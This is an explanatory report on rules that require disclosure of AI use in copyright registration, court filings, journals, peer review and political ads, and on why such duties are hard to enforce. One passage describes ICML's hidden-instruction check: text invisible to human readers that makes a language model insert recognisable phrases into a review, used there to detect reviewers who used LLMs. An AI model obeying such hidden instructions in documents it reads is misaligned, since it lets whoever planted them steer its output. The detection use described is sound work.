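# Enforcing disclosure of AI use when detection is unreliable

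## What a duty to disclose AI use is, and why it is hard to check

Since 2023, copyright offices, courts, academic journals and election authorities have adopted *disclosure duties*, rules that require people to state whether, and sometimes how, they used artificial intelligence (AI) to produce a work, a court filing, a review or an advertisement. Most of these rules concern generative AI, software that produces new text, images or sound on request, and especially large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. When someone discloses nothing, these institutions can seldom tell whether there was anything to disclose.

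The Federal Court of Canada has required disclosure of AI use since December 2023. The Court's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024) requires a party whose document contains AI-generated content to declare this in the first paragraph, where one sentence is enough. An immigration lawyer left out this declaration when he filed a motion prepared with Visto.ai, a legal research tool. The Court could not find two of the cases he relied on. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Verify and Disclose AI Use* (2025), he at first described the missing cases as "mis-cited", and he admitted to using AI only after the Court had issued the last of several directions to produce a book of authorities, a collection of the cases he cited. Associate Judge Catharine Moore of the Federal Court (2025) ordered him to pay 100 Canadian dollars personally. She said that using AI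 was not itself a fault and that the real issue was his failure to declare it.

In principle, declaring his use of AI would not have counted against him, because the Court's notice says it will draw no adverse inference from a declaration. But if the two cases had been real, the Court would have had no reason to ask whether he had used AI. Nobody knows how many filings involve undeclared AI use that nothing in the filing reveals. Paul Crampton, then chief justice, put the number of declarations at "only three or four" in almost 28,000 filings in 2024, as reported in CBA National's *‘If you're going to be using AI, we want to know’*.

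### Disclosure, bans, verification and automatic labels

A disclosure duty, unlike a ban, leaves people free to use AI as long as they admit it. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), explain that the conference forbade some of its 2026 reviewers to use LLMs at all and allowed others to use them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. Both policies restricted how reviewers could use LLMs, so neither was purely a disclosure duty.

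A *verification duty* is a rule that the person who signs must have checked the content, whatever tool produced it. Ontario's courts, for example, require a lawyer who files a factum (a written argument) to certify that every authority cited in it is authentic. A lawyer who drafted the whole factum with AI can sign without mentioning AI, provided they checked each case. A lawyer who made up a case cannot honestly sign, even if they didn't use AI. Both disclosure and verification duties can take the form of a *certification*, a signed statement that exposes the signer to a penalty if it is false. Some bodies require filers to certify both AI use and checking. The Ontario Land Tribunal has filers declare in one statement that they used AI and that they reviewed every authority (Macintosh Zheng, 2026, *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use*).

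Software can also label its own output, for instance by writing a tag into an image file. This works only if the toolmaker cooperates and the tag survives later copying and editing, whereas a disclosure duty depends on a person's honesty.

### Five settings

Rules vary considerably within each setting, so the table below gives one or two examples for each. The copyright row follows the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023), and the court row follows the Canadian notice. The duties in the two academic rows come from Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals*. The penalty for authors comes from Polar Research's *LLMs (such as ChatGPT) and other artificial intelligence tools*, and the penalty for reviewers comes from ICML's *LLM Policy*, which applies it to breaches of an assigned policy, not to failures to disclose. The reviewer penalty includes *desk rejection*,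 in which editors or conference chairs reject a paper without judging its merits. The last row follows the Oregon Legislature's *SB 1571* (2024), which requires a *disclaimer*. A disclaimer is generally a notice inside a political advertisement that AI made or altered its content, but Oregon's need only state that someone has manipulated the image or recording.

| Setting | Who must disclose, and to whom | What triggers the duty | What silence can cost |
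|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright registration | The applicant, to the copyright office | AI-generated content that is more than *de minimis* (too slight for the law to notice) | The office may cancel the registration; a court may disregard it if the applicant knowingly gave false information that mattered to the outcome |
| Court filings | The party or lawyer, to the court and the other parties | Content that AI directly generated, in a role like a co-author's | Costs, sometimes against the lawyer personally; removal of the document; possible contempt proceedings |
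| Journal manuscripts | The author, to editors and, on publication, to readers | Substantive AI changes to sentences or structure; basic spelling and grammar checks are exempt | Refusal to publish, or retraction |
| Peer reviews | The reviewer, in the report to the journal | Any AI use beyond basic spelling and grammar checks | Under a conference's ban: desk rejection of the reviewer's own papers |
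| Political advertisements | The campaign or other advertiser, to the audience | A realistic but false image, audio or video of a person that a reasonable viewer would take for real; satire is exempt | A court order to stop; a civil penalty of up to $10,000 |

The recipients want the information for different reasons. A copyright examiner needs it to decide what the applicant can own, because the Copyright Office holds that copyright protects only human authorship. An opposing lawyer needs it as a warning to read the citations more carefully. Crampton gave that reason in an interview with Schmitz (2025), *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers*, and also raised the prospect of contempt proceedings against lawyers who ignore the rule.

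How an institution asks about AI use also matters. If a rule relies on people to volunteer the information, someone can hide AI use by staying silent, without telling an explicit lie. Since 2023, the JAMA Network, a group of medical journals, has required authors and reviewers to answer questions about AI use, according to *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues. To hide AI use there, a person has to give a false answer. Some people may be reluctant to lie, but the questions give editors no new way to check the answers.

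### A fact that only the discloser knows

A duty to disclose AI use requires writers to say how they produced a text. Writers know this, and their chat logs may record it, but readers don't have access to that knowledge or those logs. Elsevier advises authors to keep their prompts, outputs and drafts, and expects them to provide documentation if editors ask. If authors keep these records, evidence exists, but the person under suspicion holds it.

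Sometimes even that person does not know. The Federal Court requires lawyers who take over a file to make "best efforts" to find out whether the earlier documents contain AI content. American lawyers can have a similar problem with their own work. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) points out that Lexis and Westlaw, the standard legal databases, have used AI to rank search results for decades. A lawyer under an order to disclose any "use of AI" may therefore be using it without knowing it.

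The finished text gives little evidence of whether its author used AI. Words pasted from a chatbot carry no record of their origin, and editing soon changes the phrasing. An *AI-text detector* is software that estimates from the wording alone whether a language model wrote a text. The reliability of its results depends partly on its *false positive rate*, the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags as AI-written, and partly on the *base rate*, the share of all the texts checked that really are AI-written. If few of the texts are AI-written, even a low false positive rate can mean that many of the people flagged are innocent. Researchers can avoid accusing anybody by making a *group-level estimate*, which gives the amount of AI text in a large collection without identifying the items that contain it. An editor may learn from such an estimate that many authors failed to disclose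 AI use, but cannot use it to act against any particular author.

AI use also varies in degree. *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), from the STM Association, the trade body of academic publishers, distinguishes nine activities, including correcting language, translating, drawing illustrations, suggesting references and drafting text. The association's earlier guidelines require no disclosure for language correction and recommend prohibiting the presentation of AI-generated data as real results. Each publisher decides how to treat the uses in between, and the association declines to define AI unambiguously.

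Publishers have found it hard to decide which uses of AI authors should declare. Springer Nature asks authors to declare AI-assisted copy editing in its *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers*, but exempts it in another version of the guidance, *AI guidance for our researchers and communities*. Some editors quoted in Open Library of Humanities' *AI Policy Editorial Consultation Report* (2026) doubted that authors could realistically declare every use, because so many ordinary tools now contain AI.

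### One translated paragraph

A researcher might write a paragraph in Portuguese, have a language model translate it into English and then edit the English by hand. Cambridge University Press' *Preparing your materials* lists translation of one's own work among the uses that authors should always declare. Elsevier also asks authors to disclose translations, and editing the output doesn't remove that duty, since the publisher's standard declaration already has authors state that they reviewed and edited it. For abstracts at its 2026 annual meeting, however, the American Association for Cancer Research let authors use AI to translate their own text and required disclosure only if the AI produced new material, according to Enago's *American Association for Cancer Research AI Guidelines*, a summary by an editing company.

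The answer also differs outside the journals. The Federal Court's test is whether the role of AI "resembles that of a co-author", which a translator's arguably does not. Crampton nevertheless told Schmitz that AI translations need a declaration, because they may be inaccurate. For copyright, it would presumably matter how long the paragraph is relative to the whole work and how much a human edited it. An applicant who is unsure may state that the work contains AI-generated material and let the U.S. Copyright Office follow up. Oregon's statute does not require disclosure of the paragraph in a campaign leaflet, because it covers only images, audio and video, but it could well require disclosure of a synthetic recording of the candidate speaking the translated words.

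Whether a lawyer must declare AI use can also depend on the order of work. Under the Canadian notice, a lawyer who takes a paragraph from AI and then edits it must declare it, but one who writes a paragraph, asks AI for suggestions and types in the changes does not have to. Both may end up with the same words, and then no detector, however good, could tell the two cases apart from the text.

### Proving use, proving breach and proving falsehood

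When enforcers suspect someone, they may try to prove use (AI contributed to the text), breach (the rule required this person to disclose that use, and they did not) or falsehood (something in the content is untrue). Each requires different evidence, and proving one does not prove the others.

Apart from a confession, the best proof of AI use so far comes from traps such as the *hidden-instruction check*. This is an instruction, invisible to a human reader, placed in a document so that a language model given the document includes a recognisable phrase in its output. ICML's organisers put one in every paper they sent out for review, with two phrases drawn at random for each paper. A reviewer who gave the paper to an LLM and pasted its answer into the review form was likely to submit both phrases. Agarwal and colleagues concede that the trap is easy to evade and may catch only the most careless.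 It also works only where the enforcer supplies a document that the suspect then gives to the model, as in peer review, so it can't be used to check a novelist registering a copyright.

Proving that someone used AI does not always prove that they broke a disclosure rule. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran a detector on manuscripts and reviews at ten cancer journals and judged its false positives to be very rare, but they could not tell whether AI had generated, translated or edited a passage. If a rule exempts editing, a positive result would not prove a breach even if the detector were perfect. A ban is easier to enforce in this respect, because a reviewer who agreed not to use an LLM breaks the agreement by using one for any purpose.

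False content is often easier to establish than AI use, because someone can look it up. A *fabricated citation* (or hallucinated citation) is a reference to a case or paper that does not exist, typically one that a language model invented. A search of the legal databases will usually expose it. In *Lloyd's Register Canada v. Choi*, a man representing himself had cited a non-existent decision. He admitted using AI for drafting and preliminary research but denied that it had invented the case, saying he had meant a different one and miswritten the citation. Justice Simon Fothergill of the Federal Court (2025) rejected the explanation, struck the man's motion record from the file and awarded 500 dollars in costs. Anyone with database access could confirm that the decision did not exist, but AI's role in it had to be inferred, against the man's denial. Charlotin's database of court decisions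 about AI-invented material also includes some in which AI use was only alleged.

Looking things up has limits. In the immigration case, the research tool also misstated a legal test and cited a real but irrelevant decision for it, an error that only someone who opened the decision would notice. In copyright registration there may be nothing to look up, because a novel is neither true nor false. The statement that matters is about who wrote it, and the enforcer can refute that only by proving AI use. Oregon's statute partly avoids this problem because it covers AI "or similar digital technology" and applies only to depictions of things that did not happen. The state must still show that someone altered the recording on purpose, but not exactly which tool they used.

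### Four views and the facts they depend on

There are four main views on what to do. Supporters of compulsory disclosure would require it anyway, because a rule tells honest people what others expect of them and allows punishment whenever undisclosed use is discovered. Others would punish false content, whatever tool produced it, and hold the signer responsible for checking it. A third group would build proof into the process, so that evidence already exists when somebody breaks the rule. Critics of labelling laws would limit compulsory labels, because they think the state should not force notices onto lawful speech without a strong reason.

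Part of the disagreement is about values, but much of it is about facts. One is how many people comply when nobody can check, since a duty that almost everyone ignores gives courts and readers little information. Another is whether people lose trust, credit or success by admitting AI use. This loss is called the *disclosure penalty*, and Macintosh Zheng argues that some litigants will stay silent unless courts promise not to hold an admission against them. The views also differ on what detectors can prove, because disclosure duties would be much easier to enforce if a detector's result could safely justify punishing someone. The remaining question is what happens to trust in work presented as human-verified. A verification duty loses much of its value if readers come to suspect that signers have not really checked. If readers take every unlabelled text for human work, a disclosure duty that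 few obey may mislead them more than no duty at all.

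## The case for compulsory disclosure, with copyright registration as the main example

Supporters of compulsory disclosure generally accept that nobody can check most of the statements people make under it, but they think it worthwhile for three reasons. Readers who know that a work contains AI material can examine it more closely. Honest people learn from a published rule what others expect of them. And once an institution requires an answer, anyone who conceals AI use has made a false statement, which the institution can punish if the truth comes out. The Federal Court of Canada, for example, penalised the immigration lawyer for failing to declare his AI use.

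Copyright registration in the United States is a good test of this reasoning because it has a written threshold, an application form, and penalties for false statements. The test is also hard, because when someone submits a novel under a human name, the examiner at the U.S. Copyright Office has no record to check for AI use.

### The human-authorship rule

The U.S. Copyright Office asks about AI because it can register only what a human created. In its March 2023 guidance, the Office traced this rule to an 1884 Supreme Court case about a photograph. The defendant, accused of copying the photograph, argued that it had no author because a camera had made it. The Court upheld the copyright because the photograph represented the photographer's own ideas, and throughout its opinion the Court referred to authors as persons. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has since held that a book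 of messages attributed to spirits qualifies for copyright only if humans selected and arranged them, and that a monkey cannot register the photographs it takes.

For AI output, the Copyright Office looks at who determined the words, images or sounds. Someone who asks a chatbot for a poem about copyright law in Shakespeare's style chooses the subject and style, but the software determines the rhymes and the words in each line. The Office compares this user to a customer commissioning an artist. Users can still claim copyright in what they add themselves, such as a creative arrangement of AI images or substantial changes to them. In *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter* (2026), the head of the Office told a Senate subcommittee that prompts alone were unlikely to be a sufficient human contribution, given the technology available when the Office studied the question.

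The courts have confirmed part of this position. Stephen Thaler had named his "Creativity Machine" as the sole author of an image. According to IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026), a federal appeals court held in March 2025 that the Copyright Act requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. Thaler had claimed no human contribution, so the appeals court did not decide how much human direction copyright requires.

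Two other lawsuits raise that question. Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to make a picture with the image generator Midjourney, then refined it in Photoshop. His suit against the Office was still pending in August 2026 (Vondran, 2026, *How to Copyright an AI-Generated Image*). Ankit Sahni sued in May 2026 after the Office refused to register his photograph of a sunset, which AI software had reworked in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. It is unclear what the Office would want Sahni to exclude, since the photograph and the choice of style were both his. The disclosure duty is easiest to apply when an applicant can separate the human parts from the AI parts.

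### What applicants have to disclose

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (2023) is the transcript of a public webinar in which two officials, Robert Kasunic and Erik Bertin, explained when applicants must disclose AI material. They must disclose it if it would qualify for copyright if a human had made it. An artist who draws a car and a deer and has AI add the forest must disclose the forest, but doesn't have to disclose using AI to sharpen a scene drawn entirely by hand. A novelist may take plot ideas, character names and sample dialogue from AI without disclosing anything, provided none of the generated text ends up in the book. But a children's author who got stuck six or seven times and had AI write two rhyming lines each time must disclose those lines.

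Audience members wanted a more precise threshold, but Kasunic replied that no single number of words, pixels or musical notes could apply to every kind of work.

Applicants disclose AI use on the Office's Standard Application. They state what the human author contributed in the "Author Created" field and fill in "Material Excluded" and "New Material Included" on the "Limitation of Claim" screen. A writer whose book has AI illustrations can tick "text" as the new material and write "artwork generated by AI" as the excluded material. She submits the whole book, but the registration covers only her text. She should not list the AI tool as an author.

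Most of this procedure predates generative AI. Applicants already had to exclude material that was previously published, previously registered, in the public domain or owned by someone else. Kasunic described AI output as a fifth category, and the Office saw no need for a special form.

People who left AI material out of an earlier application can correct it. If the application is pending, they tell the Office, and staff add a note for the examiner. If the Office has already registered the work, they file a supplementary registration, which adds the exclusion to the public record. It is less clear how far this is compulsory for older works. In *When Registering Works Incorporating AI-Generated Material, It Pays to Be Truthful*, the copyright lawyers Chauvet and Mottahed (2025) describe the duty as retroactive. However, Kasunic said in the webinar that the Office did not require the correction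 for works submitted before 16 March 2023, when the guidance took effect.

### What readers learn from a disclosure

Bertin described an exclusion as a flag on the registration that alerts courts and the public that the work contains something the registration does not cover. The flag is deliberately vague. For the children's book, "Some text generated by AI" is enough, so somebody who wants to reuse a few of its rhymes learns that some are unprotected, but not which ones. Kasunic promised that the Office would never demand a detailed spreadsheet of AI uses. Requiring so little detail makes compliance easy, but it leaves readers to do most of the closer examination with little guidance.

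Registrations without a flag are harder to interpret. Kasunic recommended that authors register their own work before they apply AI to it, because they then have nothing to disclose. For example, a novelist can write in Spanish, register the Spanish text and publish only an AI translation into English. This is legitimate, since anyone who copies the English version also infringes the Spanish one. But the registration doesn't show that AI produced the version people read.

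Flags are also rare. Perlmutter testified that by May 2026 the Office had registered more than 7,000 claims with AI material excluded. That total covers more than three years, yet 7,000 is less than 2 percent of the 415,780 registrations the U.S. Copyright Office (2025) issued in fiscal year 2025 alone. With so few flags, the lack of one is weak evidence of human authorship. The compliance rate is unknown, because nobody knows how many registered works contain enough AI material to need disclosure.

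### Whether the rule changes what honest people do

Before the 2023 guidance, some applicants named an AI system as author or co-author, and some explained its role in a note to the Office. Others disclosed nothing on the form but mentioned an AI tool in the work's title or acknowledgments. An author who thanks an AI tool in the acknowledgments is probably not trying to hide it, and may not have known to tell the Office. A rule with a designated field is useful for such people even if nobody checks the answers.

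In June 2023 the Copyright Office knew of fewer than 100 claims involving generative AI. By 2026 it had registered more than 7,000. Some of that growth must come from wider use of AI, and the figures don't show how much comes from the disclosure rule.

Publishers have also written the duty to disclose into contracts. Maria Backman, counsel at the educational publisher Benchmark Education, described her company's approach in a panel discussion published as *My Own Three Hands* (Gates, Backman and colleagues, 2025). The company requires authors and illustrators to disclose AI use and treats failure to do so as a material breach, a violation serious enough to justify ending a contract. It also asks illustrators for sketches as they work. It does this because it wants to own the copyright in its books, and AI material weakens its claim. Backman doubted that such close supervision would be practical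 on a larger scale, but successive sketches give a publisher evidence of how an illustrator works, which the Copyright Office does not get from a finished picture.

### What silence can cost

Applicants certify that the information they give is correct to the best of their knowledge. Someone who claims all the text and artwork in a book and excludes nothing has therefore stated who created them. If the statement is false, the Copyright Office can cancel the registration, and a court can disregard the registration. Chauvet and Mottahed add that anyone who knowingly misrepresents an important fact in an application commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $2,500.

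Under section 411(b) of the Copyright Act, a court can disregard a registration only if the applicant knew that information in the application was inaccurate and the Copyright Office would have refused the registration had it known the truth. When a party to a lawsuit alleges that an applicant knowingly included inaccurate information, the court must ask the head of the Office whether it would have refused.

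In *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an applicant loses a copyright registration over inaccurate information only if it had "actual, subjective" knowledge that the information was wrong. Unicolors, a maker of fabric designs, had registered 31 designs in a single application, which the rules allowed only if it had published them all together. It had not, but the Court held that a mistake about the law can excuse an inaccuracy just as a mistake about the facts can.

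This decision gives the published guidance practical effect. Kasunic thought that courts would probably not treat omissions from before March 2023 as knowing, because the Office had not yet announced the duty. Later applicants cannot plead ignorance of the duty as easily, and a court may find that they deliberately avoided learning about it. But an applicant who sincerely believed that the AI material was too slight to matter has not knowingly given false information, and the threshold is so uncertain that this belief will often be plausible.

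Lawyers could also argue over whether the Office would have refused the registration. Kasunic said that disclosure only occasionally leads to refusal, so a copyright owner could argue that the Office would have registered the human-made parts. The other side could reply that the Office would have refused the claim as written. Allen's case supports that reply. The government argued that he could have registered his Photoshop work if he had excluded the AI-generated portions, but he declined and got no registration.

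No court appears to have invalidated a registration over undisclosed AI material so far, but there are precedents for other omissions. In 1991 a federal court in New York declined to enforce a copyright because the owner had not explained why the application failed to mention that the work was based on an earlier one. Kasunic said that even if a registration survives, leaving AI material out of the application does not give the owner the right to sue over that material.

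These penalties give the weakest incentive for honesty to the applicants whose claims are least valid. The author of a mostly human-written novel gives up little by excluding a few AI passages, and hiding them puts an otherwise valid registration at risk. But if a picture came entirely from a prompt, an honest application leads to refusal, while one that omits the AI use may produce a certificate to show to buyers and alleged infringers. If the Office finds out, the applicant loses a registration they could never have obtained honestly and may also have to pay a fine.

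### How the Office has found out

The Office seldom investigates the facts in an application. Chauvet and Mottahed explain that it accepts them unless they are implausible or conflict with other information known to the Office or the public. It could hardly do otherwise with roughly 450 full-time employees for all its duties and a workload that its brief against Allen put at about half a million applications a year (U.S. Copyright Office, 2026).

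In the best-known case, Kristina Kashtanova applied to the Copyright Office to register *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with images made in Midjourney. The application named Kashtanova as the author and did not mention AI. The Office accepted the application as written and registered the whole book. Kashtanova then announced on social media that the Office had registered the AI artwork, and the Office asked for more information. In February 2023, a few weeks before it published its guidance, the Office cancelled the registration and issued a narrower one. Knowing Machines' *Registration of “Zarya of the Dawn”* records that the replacement covers the text and the way Kashtanova selected and arranged the text and images, but not the individual images.

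Allen did not disclose AI use in his application either, but the Office already knew about his picture because it had won a prize at the Colorado State Fair, according to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* (2026). In both cases the Office learned of the AI use through publicity. The Office is unlikely to contact an applicant who tells nobody about using AI and whose work attracts no attention.

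Competitors cannot easily get a suspicious registration cancelled by reporting it, because the Copyright Office generally refuses to consider cancellation requests from anyone except the registered claimant. A person who suspects that a rival's illustrations came from Midjourney will usually have to wait for a lawsuit before challenging the registration.

### Lawsuits as a delayed check

People accused of copying a work have a strong reason to find out whether AI generated the part they copied, because if it did, they may have infringed nothing. In American civil lawsuits, they can investigate through discovery, in which each side can require the other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Dori Hanswirth, a copyright litigator on the panel published by Gates and colleagues, recalled that lawyers already used discovery when something about a registration looked "a little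 fishy". An applicant who hid AI use might therefore have to produce drafts and chat logs years later.

Defendants regularly attack registrations on other grounds. In *Trevor Baylis v Valve Corp* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office describes registering a claim after accepting the applicant's representations as true. The applicant then sued Valve, a video game distributor, which challenged the registration's validity. These disputes can be slow. The Office's *Response of the Register of Copyrights* (2026) concerns whether a woman suing over a builder's brochure had failed to disclose that others supplied much of its content. The case began in 2020, but the court did not send the Office that question until January 2026.

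Proving undisclosed AI use would be harder. Gili Karev, another litigator on the panel, said a defendant would have to show that the owner used AI and failed to exclude its output, and that the defendant did not copy the human-made parts. Some of the evidence may no longer exist, since OpenAI's policy at the time was to erase chats within 30 days after a user deleted them. Reed Smith's *This is not the defense you're looking for* also describes a case about a photograph of a dog on a scale, in which a federal court in Pennsylvania rejected the argument that a work should lose protection because AI could have created something similar.

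Judges may also limit what a defendant can demand. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney for copyright infringement, and Midjourney asked for information about the studios' own AI use. A magistrate judge ordered the studios to produce some of it but found the broader requests irrelevant or privileged (Atkins, 2026, *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*). Midjourney had argued partly that the studios' own conduct should count against them, but the judge saw no sign that their AI use had injured Midjourney (Tushnet, 2026, *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*). The district judge later questioned the limits, according to the Daily Journal's *Midjourney presses studios for broader AI discovery in copyright case*. This dispute was not about who had created the studios' works, so it doesn't settle what a defendant could obtain after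 raising a credible doubt about authorship. Such a defendant would have a better argument for seeing the owner's records, because authorship is central to the claim.

The bigger limitation is that very few works reach a court. Kasunic told the webinar that the Office examines more claims in a day than the federal courts review in a year. He meant this as praise for the registration system, but it also shows how rarely defendants can test what an applicant wrote. Owners sue over works that earn money or that somebody worth suing has copied, and many disputes settle before anyone exchanges documents. The Copyright Claims Board, a cheaper tribunal for small claims that Congress authorised in 2020, had received just over 2,000 claims by May 2026. A film studio has to consider that an opponent may one day read its files, but someone who registers hundreds of generated illustrations and never sues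 over them runs almost no such risk.

Many other countries could not copy this arrangement as it stands. Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, works are protected without registration, and countries such as the United Kingdom and Australia keep no official copyright register. Authors there file no application in which they could disclose AI use, although a defendant can still dispute authorship in court.

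### The objection that disclosure is paperwork

Zachary Cooper, a legal scholar and musician on the same panel, argued that the Office can only "track them or trust them". Tracking artists would require monitoring software in every creative program, which he considered an unacceptable intrusion into their work. He thought trusting them would fail too, even when they are honest. A person who finds 300 pictures on an old hard drive may not remember which ones involved AI and would have to guess. In his view, keeping careful records would only cause artists to lose their rights.

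Cooper also thought the rule punished the wrong people. An artist who does something possible only with AI cannot hide it, while a person who has AI produce an ordinary drawing can claim to have spent a week on it.

The Office's defenders can answer the complaint about record-keeping. Hanswirth pointed out that the duty concerns generative AI, not every use of Photoshop, and an applicant who doesn't remember the details can write "some artwork generated by AI" and let the examiner ask questions. Records can also help an author. Kashtanova kept the copyright in the text and arrangement of *Zarya of the Dawn* after explaining how the book was made. But making the statement easier to write also makes it less informative.

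People who lie are a more serious problem for the duty. Its supporters can reply that a false application leaves its author exposed for as long as the registration matters, and that buyers of rights will want assurances before they pay. This defence is reasonable for valuable works, where contracts and litigation give people a reason to be truthful. For other works, compliance depends mainly on conscience, and applicants may think that honesty will hurt them. Allen explained how he had used Midjourney once the Office questioned him, and the Office refused to register his picture. Cooper predicted that if Allen loses in court, no artist will ever again admit to using hundreds of prompts.

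## The case for punishing false content instead: courts and fabricated citations

A judge reading a brief mainly needs to know whether the law it cites is real, which anyone with access to a legal database can check. This is easier than the copyright examiner's task of determining who made a work, which the work itself seldom reveals. Many judges and lawyers therefore think courts should punish false content and not regulate AI use. On this view, the person who signs a document is responsible for its accuracy, whether an error came from a chatbot, a junior colleague or the signer's own haste.

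The Ninth Circuit took this position in *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026). Two lawyers at a California immigration firm had filed briefs containing nonexistent cases, invented quotations and false descriptions of real cases. The firm forbade AI and told the law graduates who wrote its briefs to check every citation, but no licensed lawyer read the cited cases. The court disciplined both lawyers and stressed that the use of AI was not the reason. It held that a lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing a false brief, and that it generally doesn't matter whether the falsehood came from an AI tool or from the lawyer's "own natural intelligence".

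### Rule 11, step by step

In civil cases in the federal trial courts, the signer's responsibility comes mainly from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which is decades older than ChatGPT. It requires a lawyer, or a party who has no lawyer, to sign every pleading, motion and similar paper. The court must strike an unsigned paper unless the filer promptly corrects the omission.

*Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (Grossman, Grimm and Brown, 2023) explains that anyone who signs a court filing, submits it or later relies on it in argument certifies to the court that it has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay. They also certify that its legal claims are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it, that evidence supports its factual claims or probably will after further investigation, and that any denials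 of fact have a similar basis.

The signer certifies all this to the best of their knowledge, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A lawyer who checked properly and still got something wrong has therefore not broken Rule 11, but copying a case from a chatbot without looking it up is not a reasonable inquiry.

An opponent who suspects a breach must first send a motion for sanctions to the signer, who then has 21 days to withdraw or correct the document before the opponent may file the motion. A judge who notices the problem can instead order the signer to "show cause", or explain why the court should not impose a sanction. The court may sanction any lawyer, firm or party responsible for a breach, but only as far as necessary to deter them and others from doing the same. Appeals courts use their own procedural rules and their inherent power to discipline lawyers, and neither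 they nor trial courts have to establish whether anyone used AI.

### Why a citation is easy to check

A fabricated citation can be exposed by looking it up, but there is no equivalent way to check for AI use. An American case citation tells readers where to find the case. One of the invented cases in *Lnu*, "Eduardo v. Garland, 28 F.4th 742", should begin on page 742 of volume 28 of the Federal Reporter's fourth series. If that page holds something else and a search for the name finds nothing, the case does not exist. The search takes minutes, and software can do much of it. Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist whose database is the main record of these incidents, has built an automatic reference checker.

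Courts can therefore punish a fabrication without deciding whether AI produced it. The *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), compiled by the legal-data company Vaquill AI, lists 19 American matters in which courts penalised lawyers, including three examples of this. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, publicly admonished a lawyer who had cited three nonexistent cases and denied using AI. It did not decide whether the denial was true. The Nebraska Supreme Court also left the question of AI use undecided when it dismissed a divorce appeal whose brief contained four fictitious cases and referred the lawyer for discipline. Two other lawyers refused to answer the Sixth Circuit's questions about how they had prepared their briefs, and the court still ordered them to pay $15,000 each plus their opponents' legal fees.

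Punishing fabricated citations still requires someone to look the cases up. In *Lnu*, the government's lawyers answered the opening brief without flagging the invented cases. Charlotin's database also includes a California appeal from May 2026 in which both a lawyer and a judge are listed as users of AI-generated material, including one invented case. The appeals court reversed the judgment.

### Disclosure orders, certificates and courts that added nothing

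American judges first responded to fabricated citations by requiring disclosure. On 27 May 2023 the *New York Times* reported on *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers had filed invented cases from ChatGPT. Three days later Judge Brantley Starr in Texas told everyone appearing before him to certify either that they would not use generative AI to draft any part of their filings or that a human would check whatever it drafted. In June Judge Michael Baylson in Pennsylvania required filers to disclose any use of AI, not just generative AI, and to certify that every citation was accurate. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes in Illinois asked filers to name the tool and explain how they had used it. Judge Stephen Vaden of the Court of International Trade asked them to identify the passages AI had drafted and certify that using it had not disclosed confidential business information. Each order bound only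 the people appearing before that judge, so a lawyer could face different duties in two cases at the same courthouse.

Some federal courts have since adopted district-wide rules. The rules in Nebraska and Hawaii require lawyers to disclose AI use and certify that they have verified the output, according to National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026).

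Florida has moved away from disclosure. Since 15 June 2026, signing a filing in its state courts has meant representing that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". This applies to everyone who signs, including people without a lawyer, and they do not have to mention AI. The state's Supreme Court adopted this sentence mainly to replace a variety of local orders on AI disclosure and certification, as National Law Review's *AI Hallucinations in Court Filings Continue* (2026) explains. The court also listed the available sanctions, from a reprimand to dismissal of the case, to make clear that judges can impose them.

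Other courts decided that they needed no new rule. The Illinois Supreme Court advised judges not to require disclosure, because it considered existing professional conduct rules sufficient. Its guidance isn't binding, and several Illinois judges require disclosure anyway. The Fifth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, rejected a proposed rule on generative AI in 2024 for the same reason, according to a news report in TheNigeriaLawyer. Even without that rule, the court ordered a lawyer in *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026) to pay $2,500 because she had used AI to write most or all of a reply brief, had not verified the result and had not been forthcoming when the court asked about it.

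### The argument against standing orders, and the reply

Grossman, a lawyer and computer scientist, Grimm, a retired federal judge, and Brown, a computer scientist, objected to the first disclosure orders within months of their release. Lawyers could not tell what the orders covered, such as whether they had to disclose polishing a brief with Grammarly or searching Westlaw. A detailed disclosure could reveal how a lawyer had prepared a case, which American law normally lets lawyers keep from their opponents. Lawyers also had to check for a special order in every new case and could face sanctions if they missed one. Grossman, Grimm and Brown also worried that the orders would scare people who cannot afford a lawyer away from a tool that might help them.

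Grossman and colleagues also thought the orders were redundant. Rule 11 and the rules of professional conduct already forbade citing cases without checking them, and the penalties included the loss of a lawyer's licence. They could not see how one judge's order would deter someone undeterred by those penalties. If courts wanted to act, Grossman and colleagues preferred court-wide rules adopted after public comment, along with plain warnings on court websites.

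Supporters of special rules reply that AI is new enough to need its own duties. Rule 11's wording does not help a layperson much, since "warranted by existing law" is not an obvious instruction to look up every case. A specific certificate gives them that instruction when they file. Disclosure can also help a judge decide which filings to read most closely, which is one reason the Federal Court of Canada requires a declaration. Lawyers have also kept filing invented cases for three years under rules that Grossman and colleagues considered an adequate deterrent.

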